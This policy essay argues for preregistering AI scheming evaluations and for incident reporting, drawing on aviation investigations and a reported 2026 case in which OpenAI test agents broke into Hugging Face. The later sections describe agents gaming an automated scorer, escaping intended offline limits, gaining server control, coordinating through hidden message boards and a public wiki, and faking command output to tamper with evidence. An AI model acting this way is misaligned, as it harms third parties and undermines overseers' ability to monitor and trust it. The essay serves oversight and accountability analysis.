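A stronger safeguard is to keep the test away from the developer until the registered run. An outside evaluator could write the scenarios, but would then need either to send them to the developer or to get access to the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would give both sides only the result, without showing the evaluator the model's weights or the developer the test. The proposal is mainly concerned with developers that train a model to behave safely on known tasks, but hiding the test would also prevent them from running it in advance.

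*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes what it calls the first evaluation of a proprietary frontier model in which the test and the weights both stayed secret. The evaluation runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the computer's operator can't look into. The enclave's fingerprint depends on what is loaded into it. If a person or the model itself changed the weights or the testing software, the fingerprint would no longer match and the run would stop.

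The method still has gaps. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but cannot rebuild it exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. The researchers have not yet extended the method to large clusters of machines. An enclave also provides evidence only about what happened inside it, so the developer could run a similar test elsewhere and not report a bad result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests proving that particular tests ran at regular intervals during training, which would reveal skipped tests but not extra ones.

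Repeating the test is simpler, because the custodian doesn't need to know what the developer ran earlier. Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of runs and the developer has published the cleanest of ten 50-run tests. If the custodian orders 100 runs on new scenarios from the same family, the chance of seeing no deception is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But the repeat would miss a developer that had trained its model to behave well on that family of scenarios. Catching this would require a different family, written by someone else.

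METR's staff at Anthropic might also notice results from tests that Anthropic had not registered. They are the closest equivalent to the nurse or FDA reviewer who could reveal a missing drug trial, but there are only six of them, all at one company.

### A new model every few weeks

According to Thomas and colleagues, anyone who registered a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next qualifying model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Companies also produce many internal versions that they never release. Writing a full entry for each version would create a great deal of paperwork, much of it identical.

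A developer could instead register one standing plan and add a short entry for each model. The plan needs a rule for which models it covers. Thomas and colleagues advise making such a rule precise enough for outsiders to apply. They found this harder than it sounds because companies keep adding and dropping model families. For scheming, a sensible rule would cover any version that employees outside the training team can use for real work. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have had an entry under this rule, so the public would have known that a result was due when OpenAI shelved the model.

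Serial numbers would help readers notice missing models, such as M7 in a standing plan that has results for only M5, M6 and M8. The entries would also show whether the developer had quietly changed the test between models. Some scenarios should stay the same so that readers can compare results, while others should be new in case the models have learned the old ones.

The developer also has to show that the model it tested is the one it went on to use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* discusses a similar problem with an insurance company, which could pass an audit with one private model and then serve its customers with another. To prevent suspicion, the company can publish a commitment to the audited model, which lets customers later check that their answers come from that model without seeing it. In the procedure described there, however, the company sees the audit data before committing,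 so it could choose or adjust a model to suit the data. A scheming registry should instead require a fingerprint of the weights before the developer sees the scenarios.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

Testers often find new kinds of misbehaviour by following up something odd, so they could not have listed these findings in a plan. For example, the attack on an open-source project that UK AISI disclosed came up during routine testing. If testers had to register every experiment, they would probably explore less, which would harm safety more than help it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite evidence that researchers who preregister recommend it but find that it adds stress and makes projects longer.

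Vaccaro proposes that researchers explore freely as long as they label that work as exploratory, and that they confirm any surprising result with a registered follow-up. She also allows plans that change in stages if the researcher decides in advance on the rule for changing them. One of her examples is giving a model more context if it scores below 20% in the pilot. For a scheming test, the rule could be that if the model mentions being tested in more than a fifth of pilot runs, the team will rebuild the simulated tools, at most three times, and report the results of every attempt.

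Registration matters most when an evaluation finds no scheming, because the value of that result depends on how hard the developer looked. A confirmed act of sabotage is worth knowing about even if no one planned the test.

Reports of high scheming rates also need a plan registered in advance. Outside researchers get attention for finding that a model schemes, and the SchemeArena results show that the rate depends heavily on the prompt. A researcher who tried many prompts and reported only the highest rate would mislead readers in the same way as a developer who reported only the lowest.

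### When a developer must register

A workable rule could require a developer to register a scheming evaluation before running it if the developer intends to rely on the result when releasing a model, giving the model more freedom inside the company, or telling the public that the model is safe. Pilots, debugging and exploration would be exempt, much as the journal editors exempted phase 1 trials. But the developer could not use a result showing no scheming from exempt work for any of these purposes until it had repeated the test under a registered plan with new scenarios.

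The rule would remove the benefit of hiding most failures. A developer would need a registered result to release a model, and a bad result would already have a registry entry and a due date. The developer could still run its own practice evaluations first, so the rule depends on someone outside the company controlling at least some of the scenarios.

Nobody currently has the power to impose registration on every developer. Outside evaluators could refuse to take part in unregistered tests, which would put some pressure on companies that want METR's or Apollo's name in their system cards. But a company could respond by testing alone. Regulators could go further and require registration by law, with an exception for dangerous details. Barnett and Thiergart allow a similar exception for the assumptions they want developers to publish, for instance where publication would alert malicious actors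 to a new way of causing harm. Registrants could give such details to a custodian instead.

Even a legal duty to register would be hard to enforce for models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders can see a public release and ask for the registered test behind it, but they can't see a manager letting a new model work unsupervised. Registration also does little about a bad result found during exempt exploratory testing if the developer then drops the model or never mentions the finding. No registry entry would be missing, so the public would learn of the result only if someone who had seen it reported it.

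## Mandatory reports and accident investigations in aviation

In the United States, aircraft operators and manufacturers must by law report many unplanned events to two separate agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, writes in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that it is an independent agency charged by Congress with establishing the facts and probable cause of all civil aviation accidents in the country. Because the NTSB is independent of the FAA, it can find the FAA at fault, as it did for the DCA collision. Pilots can also voluntarily report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence.

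### Who must report what

Under 49 CFR Part 830 (eCFR, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*), an operator must notify the nearest NTSB office immediately after any accident. An accident is an event between the first person boarding to fly and the last one getting off, in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. The rule also defines serious injury and substantial damage. For example, an injury that requires more than 48 hours in hospital is serious, but a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose is not.

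Operators must also notify the NTSB immediately of 12 kinds of serious incident, even if nobody was hurt. They include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, a landing on a taxiway, and the loss of information from more than half of an aircraft's electronic cockpit displays. Because the definitions are so specific, an airline has little room to decide afterwards that an event was not serious enough to report.

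However, the list leaves out most near misses. Part 830 defines an incident as anything short of an accident that affects or could affect safety, but operators must notify the NTSB only of the listed kinds. Part 830 also exempts aircraft that the armed forces operate.

Manufacturers have a separate duty to report to the FAA under 14 CFR 21.3, which dates from 1970. The rule lists 13 occurrences, including engine failures, fires caused by a faulty system, and flight-control defects that interfere with normal control. A manufacturer must report any failure or defect that it determines has caused one of these. If the product has already left its quality system, the manufacturer must also report any defect that it determines could cause one. A company can lose its certificate for making a false or misleading report.

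Section 21.3 is weak because the 24-hour reporting period starts only when the manufacturer itself "determines" that there is something to report. A company that investigates slowly, or persuades itself that a defect is harmless, may never reach that point. Anthropic had similar freedom when it judged whether its own model had crossed the company's threshold for AI research.

The European Union requires more. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers any event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. It has applied since November 2015, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Individuals, including captains, air traffic controllers, engineers who sign off repairs, and staff who fuel or load aircraft, must report events in listed categories that may pose a significant risk.

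| | US operators (Part 830) | US manufacturers (21.3) | EU (376/2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The aircraft's operator | The holder of a design or parts approval | Named kinds of staff, then their employer |
| What triggers a report | An accident or one of 12 kinds of serious incident | A failure or defect that the company determines has caused, or could cause, one of 13 occurrences | An event in a listed category that may pose a significant risk |
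| Deadline | Immediately, with a written report within 10 days of an accident | 24 hours after the company's determination | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the employer |

If a European employer's analysis identifies a safety risk, the employer must also send the authority its preliminary results and any planned action within 30 days, and should normally send the final results within three months. The authority can demand more if the response is inadequate.

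The regulation protects people who report. Their names never go into the national database, and employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence. According to the regulation's preamble, people who deliberately fail to report an event they were obliged to report should lose the protection and face penalties.

The public sees little of this material. Regulators and accident investigators across the EU can search a central database, and companies can ask for limited extracts. Each country must publish a safety review at least once a year, but it contains only anonymised totals, trends and the action taken. Readers can learn how many events of a certain type occurred, but usually not whether a particular airline reported a specific event.

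### From wreckage to public report

Investigators need evidence that the operator might prefer to lose, so Part 830 makes the operator responsible for preserving the wreckage, the recorders and every internal document about the accident until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Before then, people may move the wreckage only to free the injured, prevent further damage or protect the public. If possible, they must first photograph or sketch its original position.

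Large airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores the aircraft's movements and the state of its systems, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores what the crew said and heard. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The crew landed safely, but the voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the emergency. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders.

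Companies take part in the investigation because they understand their own aircraft best. Under the NTSB's party system, the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and others can supply technical staff to work under NTSB investigators. The FAA has a right to take part. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they may not release information from the investigation without permission. In June 2024, after Boeing discussed the Alaska Airlines investigation with reporters, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation.

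A manufacturer facing lawsuits has an interest in steering investigators towards someone else's mistake. NTSB investigations limit this by having several parties with opposing interests examine the same evidence. The parties can submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the Board's members vote on the conclusions.

The NTSB's investigation of the midair collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 followed the usual sequence. On 11 March it published a preliminary report and urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route. Officials and experts testified at a public hearing from 30 July to 1 August, and the Board's members voted on the findings in public on 27 January 2026. International guidance recommends a final report within 12 months where possible (Wood 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). The NTSB posts its supporting evidence in a public docket.

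US law bars anyone from using the Board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Companies can therefore help investigators without having the Board's conclusions used against them in these suits, and the Board doesn't have to write its reports with litigation in mind. Victims' lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, which present the evidence without assigning a cause, but they have to prove fault themselves. The bar does not cover criminal cases.

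The NTSB cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. For years it had recommended that more aircraft carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024, the FAA replied to one such recommendation, made after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska, that it would not add requirements. The Washington collision happened about two months later. A simulation showed that ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, instead of the roughly 20 seconds they had.

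### The flight-control function on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down automatically in those conditions. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down, then push it down again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

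This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

People at both Boeing and the FAA knew about MCAS, but those who decided what pilots needed to know did not have full information about how it changed during development. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA group responsible for pilot training had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals on the understanding that pilots would hardly ever encounter it.

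In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the wider range in November 2016 and deceived the FAA group about it. The group's 2017 report on training therefore did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals that U.S. airlines used. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots switching to the MAX needed simulator training.

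A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. An international panel of aviation regulators also found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread among separate groups. Some of the failure was poor communication rather than deceit, and a regulator can have most of the facts without anyone there putting them together.

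Boeing was also slow to disclose a fault in a light meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. The light worked only on planes whose owners had bought an optional display. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, and the company concluded that it did not affect safety. It told the FAA and the airlines only after the Lion Air crash. This is the weakness of 21.3 in practice, since whether Boeing had to report the fault depended on its own judgement about safety.

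The day before the crash, a different crew had nearly the same emergency on the same Lion Air plane. They stopped the nose-down movements by switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and flew on to Jakarta. Their log entry didn't mention that they had switched off the motor or that a stall warning had continued through the flight, so the mechanics and the next crew did not know. Indonesian investigators later classified the flight as a serious incident that should have been reported to them.

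Divers recovered Flight 610's data recorder within days, and its data showed an automatic system repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots pulled it back up. Boeing named the system, MCAS, in a message to airlines on 10 November 2018, and many pilots heard of it for the first time. After the second crash, satellite tracking showed that Flight 302 had climbed and dived in a similar pattern. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, partly because of that data, before investigators had read Flight 302's recorders. Internal messages took longer to come out than the flight data. Boeing did not give the FAA the technical pilot's messages about the simulator until October 2019.

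Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A company that seeks or holds approval for a large airliner must now tell the FAA about the design details, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change the plane's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. It must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter its earlier submissions. Flight manuals have to describe such systems and tell crews what to do if they malfunction. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

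The new duty covers hazards that 21.3 handles badly because they arise when a system works as designed. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do with the reading it received, and before the first crash there was no accident to report. The 2020 law requires a company to describe how such a system works before anything goes wrong, and to update the description when the system changes. The technical details go to the FAA rather than the public, so outsiders still depend on the agency to read them and act.

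The FAA was sometimes slow to act on what it knew. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when a congressional committee released it.

### Close passes near Reagan National Airport

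The 2025 collision killed all 67 people on an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines. The jet was approaching runway 33 at Reagan National Airport, and the helicopter was following Route 4 along the Potomac River, above the route's 200-foot limit. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal path to that runway.

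Years of data had shown that planes and helicopters often came close there. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) brings together these figures, which cover different periods:

| Source | Period | Close encounters between planes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through airlines | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85, out of 16,116 reports about the airport |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90, out of 172,518 |
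| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | None near the airport |
| Cockpit alerts about a nearby helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile apart sideways and under 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: under 1,500 feet sideways and under 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 |

When the figure of 15,214 came out in March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying there "clearly were indicators" from which someone could have spotted a trend. The figure overstates the danger, because pilots may pass fairly close if they can see the other aircraft, and radar does not show whether they could. The 85 closest passes are harder to excuse because they happened about twice a month.

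The FAA had the most data, but its officials admitted at the hearing that they had missed the signs of risk. Its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. Pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that time, but reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for voluntary reports. Another system showed 348 encounters in which planes and helicopters came within 500 feet of each other between 2018 and early 2025, but the FAA used it mainly to study how efficiently traffic flowed.

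Controllers at the airport had noticed the problem without these statistics. In 2013, a regional jet and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area as the later crash. A group that included tower controllers then proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. FAA management did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled hearing little about why. The FAA also refused to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, because its specifications reserved "hotspots" for ground movements. FAA rules required a yearly review of the chart, but the agency could not show that any had taken place.

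Other organisations had only some of the relevant information. PSA had no access to the radar counts. The Army did not take part in the programme through which airlines and the FAA pool safety data, and it did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Nearly half of the helicopters that used that section of Route 4 in the 13 months to January 2025 exceeded its altitude limit at least once. Yet none of the Army brigade's pilots had filed a hazard report on any subject in the year before the accident.

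Some people were also afraid to speak. One FAA safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final, and she described events that staff should have reported but did not. But controllers at the airport said they were comfortable using the confidential system, and they filed about 40 reports a year. The managers who received those reports did not take enough action in response.

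NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The Board found the probable cause to be that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to review the routes and available data or act on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The helicopter crew had not kept a safe distance by sight, the controllers were overloaded, and the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

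The FAA removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the crash. Controllers had been asking for this or a similar change for more than a decade.

### Detecting events that nobody reports

Planes leave records that pilots and airlines do not control. Ground radar tracks an aircraft whether or not its crew reports a close call, and onboard recorders store the alerts it received. The records of a scheming evaluation are mainly on the computers of whoever ran it, which outsiders normally cannot access.

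In the Washington radar data, planes and helicopters came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month, while pilots reported a close call about 1.5 times a month. Most of these encounters were probably not worth reporting. But they passed less than 600 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically 5.4 times a month. Even if every pilot's report had concerned one of these closer passes, pilots would have left more than two-thirds of them unreported. The NTSB notes that some pilots may not have known how close the other aircraft was, so this gap does not prove that they deliberately kept quiet.

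Detection systems also have blind spots, and the collision happened in one. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first warns of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, instructs the pilot to climb or descend. To avoid too many false alarms, it gives no instructions below 900 feet. PSA required its pilots to report these instructions but not the earlier warnings. Part 830 also requires operators to report a near collision in the air only if the system gave such an instruction. So the mandatory reports left out close passes just before landing, which were reported only if someone volunteered.

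The lack of orders at low altitudes also made the airport look safer than it was. Between February 2020 and February 2025, planes near Reagan National received 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. Anyone comparing airports by that rate would have examined others first. The earlier warnings sound at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for safety analysis.

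Public tracking data would not have filled the gap entirely. Anyone can buy the positions that aircraft broadcast, but the helicopter in the collision was not broadcasting because its equipment was set up incorrectly, though radar could still track it. An independent record is most useful when it does not depend on the cooperation of those it covers.

Reporting close passes between aircraft also requires deciding what counts as too close. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the Board, explains that early estimates of the number of close passes conflicted and that there was no standard definition. The Board recommended that the FAA write an objective definition and publish a database of every encounter that meets it. The public could then check the FAA's judgement that a particular airport is safe. An earlier public database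 of near collisions stopped receiving new entries in 2021 because the FAA was changing its software.

Data also lose value if nobody follows up promptly. Researchers studied 366 orders to climb or descend that planes received near the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their flights were triggering these orders, partly because the FAA had no established process for telling them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

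## The Hugging Face break-in and the reports that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had meant to keep them offline. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Both models ran without some of the safeguards that protect customers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but did not know whose agents they were.

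### Ten days from attack to explanation

The attack on Hugging Face's systems ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced it on 16 July. The company's monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and its staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They used an openly available model on their own machines because commercial AI models had refused to help; those models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff knew the attacker was a system of autonomous agents, but not which model ran it. They also reported the attack to law enforcement.

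On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might have made the connection by itself.

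OpenAI (2026) went public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began and one day after making the link. That was quick, partly because of luck. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the alert on 19 July was triggered by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

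### Warnings that OpenAI already had

The July announcement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. It did not mention that staff had seen agents misbehaving for weeks beforehand. The August report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that the run need not stop.
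- On 5 July, after a server outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board.
- On 7 July, hacking evaluations resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

Other agents had used leaked credentials to write to Hugging Face on 26 May, although OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

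These were near misses, and OpenAI held the evidence, much as the FAA held data on close passes near Reagan National Airport. Investigators could reconstruct what the FAA had missed from radar and other airlines' reports, but they would have needed OpenAI's files to reconstruct these incidents.

### What the outside investigators could see

On 26 August, OpenAI published one report, and METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published another. They are 37 and 91 pages long respectively, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covers the sequence of events, the company's response and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, how they worked together and what reasons they gave.

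Two employees of METR and one of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had complained about in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

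This access changed the public account of the attack. In July OpenAI had said the models were focused on stealing the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had received impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators also found that agents had tried to tamper with the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had faked the output of at least one command. All the faked output they saw was small in scale, and they saw no agent succeed in altering the original logs that the transcripts came from. Air accident investigators don't normally have to check for tampering by the aircraft itself.

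OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine and publish. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, though almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later, and addressed seven agreed questions. They could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack; OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers. They could describe the terms of the engagement freely, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote thirty passages of raw reasoning publicly, compared with over 100 in their private report, and they paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

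METR says it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It acknowledges that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Commenters on LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed out that these agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They also quoted a footnote about an analysis agent that had failed to make clear that another agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that this was deliberate, but relying on a model that took part in an attack would be a poor way to investigate models that were covering for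 each other.

One commenter wanted a neutral body to have "NTSB-level access." Unlike the NTSB, METR did not control the evidence or have final say over what it published. It was more like a party that the manufacturer had invited to look at part of the aircraft.

### Questions that stayed open

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, or how well OpenAI investigated and repaired it. The investigation also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the damage to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check its claims.

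So the answers to the most serious questions about OpenAI rest on the company's own word. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when is still an open question. The dates OpenAI has given answer part of that question, but no outside investigator has published an account of why staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why a team's observations in May did not reach the people who could have stopped the evaluations. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents in training and testing.

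According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face break-in systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, including what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

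### What the law required

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had worked through the reasons in July. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

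- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it does so demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The second condition was arguably met, since ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They couldn't tell whether the first was met, because nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents had hidden anything.

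METR's report, published 16 days after Snow spoke, supplied some of that missing evidence. The agents had extensively researched how to fake and delete records of their actions. But they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A lawyer could still argue either side. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the duty to report depends on facts that only an investigation could establish, when the purpose of reporting is to get those facts. Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, the law requires little more than the date and a short summary. New York and Illinois define critical incidents in the same words.

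OpenAI did notify the European Commission. A Commission spokesman confirmed this on 23 July but would not discuss the details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission could not enforce this until 2 August, so OpenAI notified it before a fine was a real prospect.

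Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One gap concerns unreleased models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duty applies once a model is on the market, but the research model chiefly responsible for the attack never was. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, probably helps the case for reporting. An identical attack by the research model alone might have fallen outside the law.

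It is also uncertain how serious an incident has to be to require a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the EU's AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. By October, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawyers were disputing how far the Act reaches.

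California is considering a wider reporting duty. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable.

OpenAI also supports a change. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It was concerned with serious incidents in which a model could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This description fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it would arguably not cover agents that take over only the developer's own server, as OpenAI's did in the weeks before.

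### How other cases came to light

Other incidents from the same months became public in very different ways. The table's last column gives the date when the developer or the press first described each incident publicly.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use message boards in training | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | 5 August, about ten weeks later |
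| OpenAI agents take over a server in the test environment | 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June and 5 July | 26 August at the latest |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, within days | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents attack OpenAI's research systems | 9 to 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring, on 19 July | 5 August, 17 days later |
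| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a noticeboard | 11 May to 2 July | Four outside researchers | Early September, about two months after it ended |
| Anthropic's models enter three companies' systems | During tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed it | 30 July, up to four months later |

The August dates for OpenAI's own systems come from its talk at the Black Hat security conference and its technical report. For the Anthropic case, The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports the disclosure, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests went back to April. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them before telling the public. Anthropic published its incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so it is hard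 to know whether it would have published them as soon, or at all, without that example.

ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) describes how thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a wiki edited by German software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. OpenAI did not control the site. Evidence outside the company helps only if someone looks for it, and The Next Web notes that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office found this activity, even though the agents had identified themselves.

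The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when it arrived. OpenAI also acknowledged, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS, that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour when it occurs in training, evaluation or deployment. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would set criteria for when and how to disclose these incidents, and hoped other developers could use them too.

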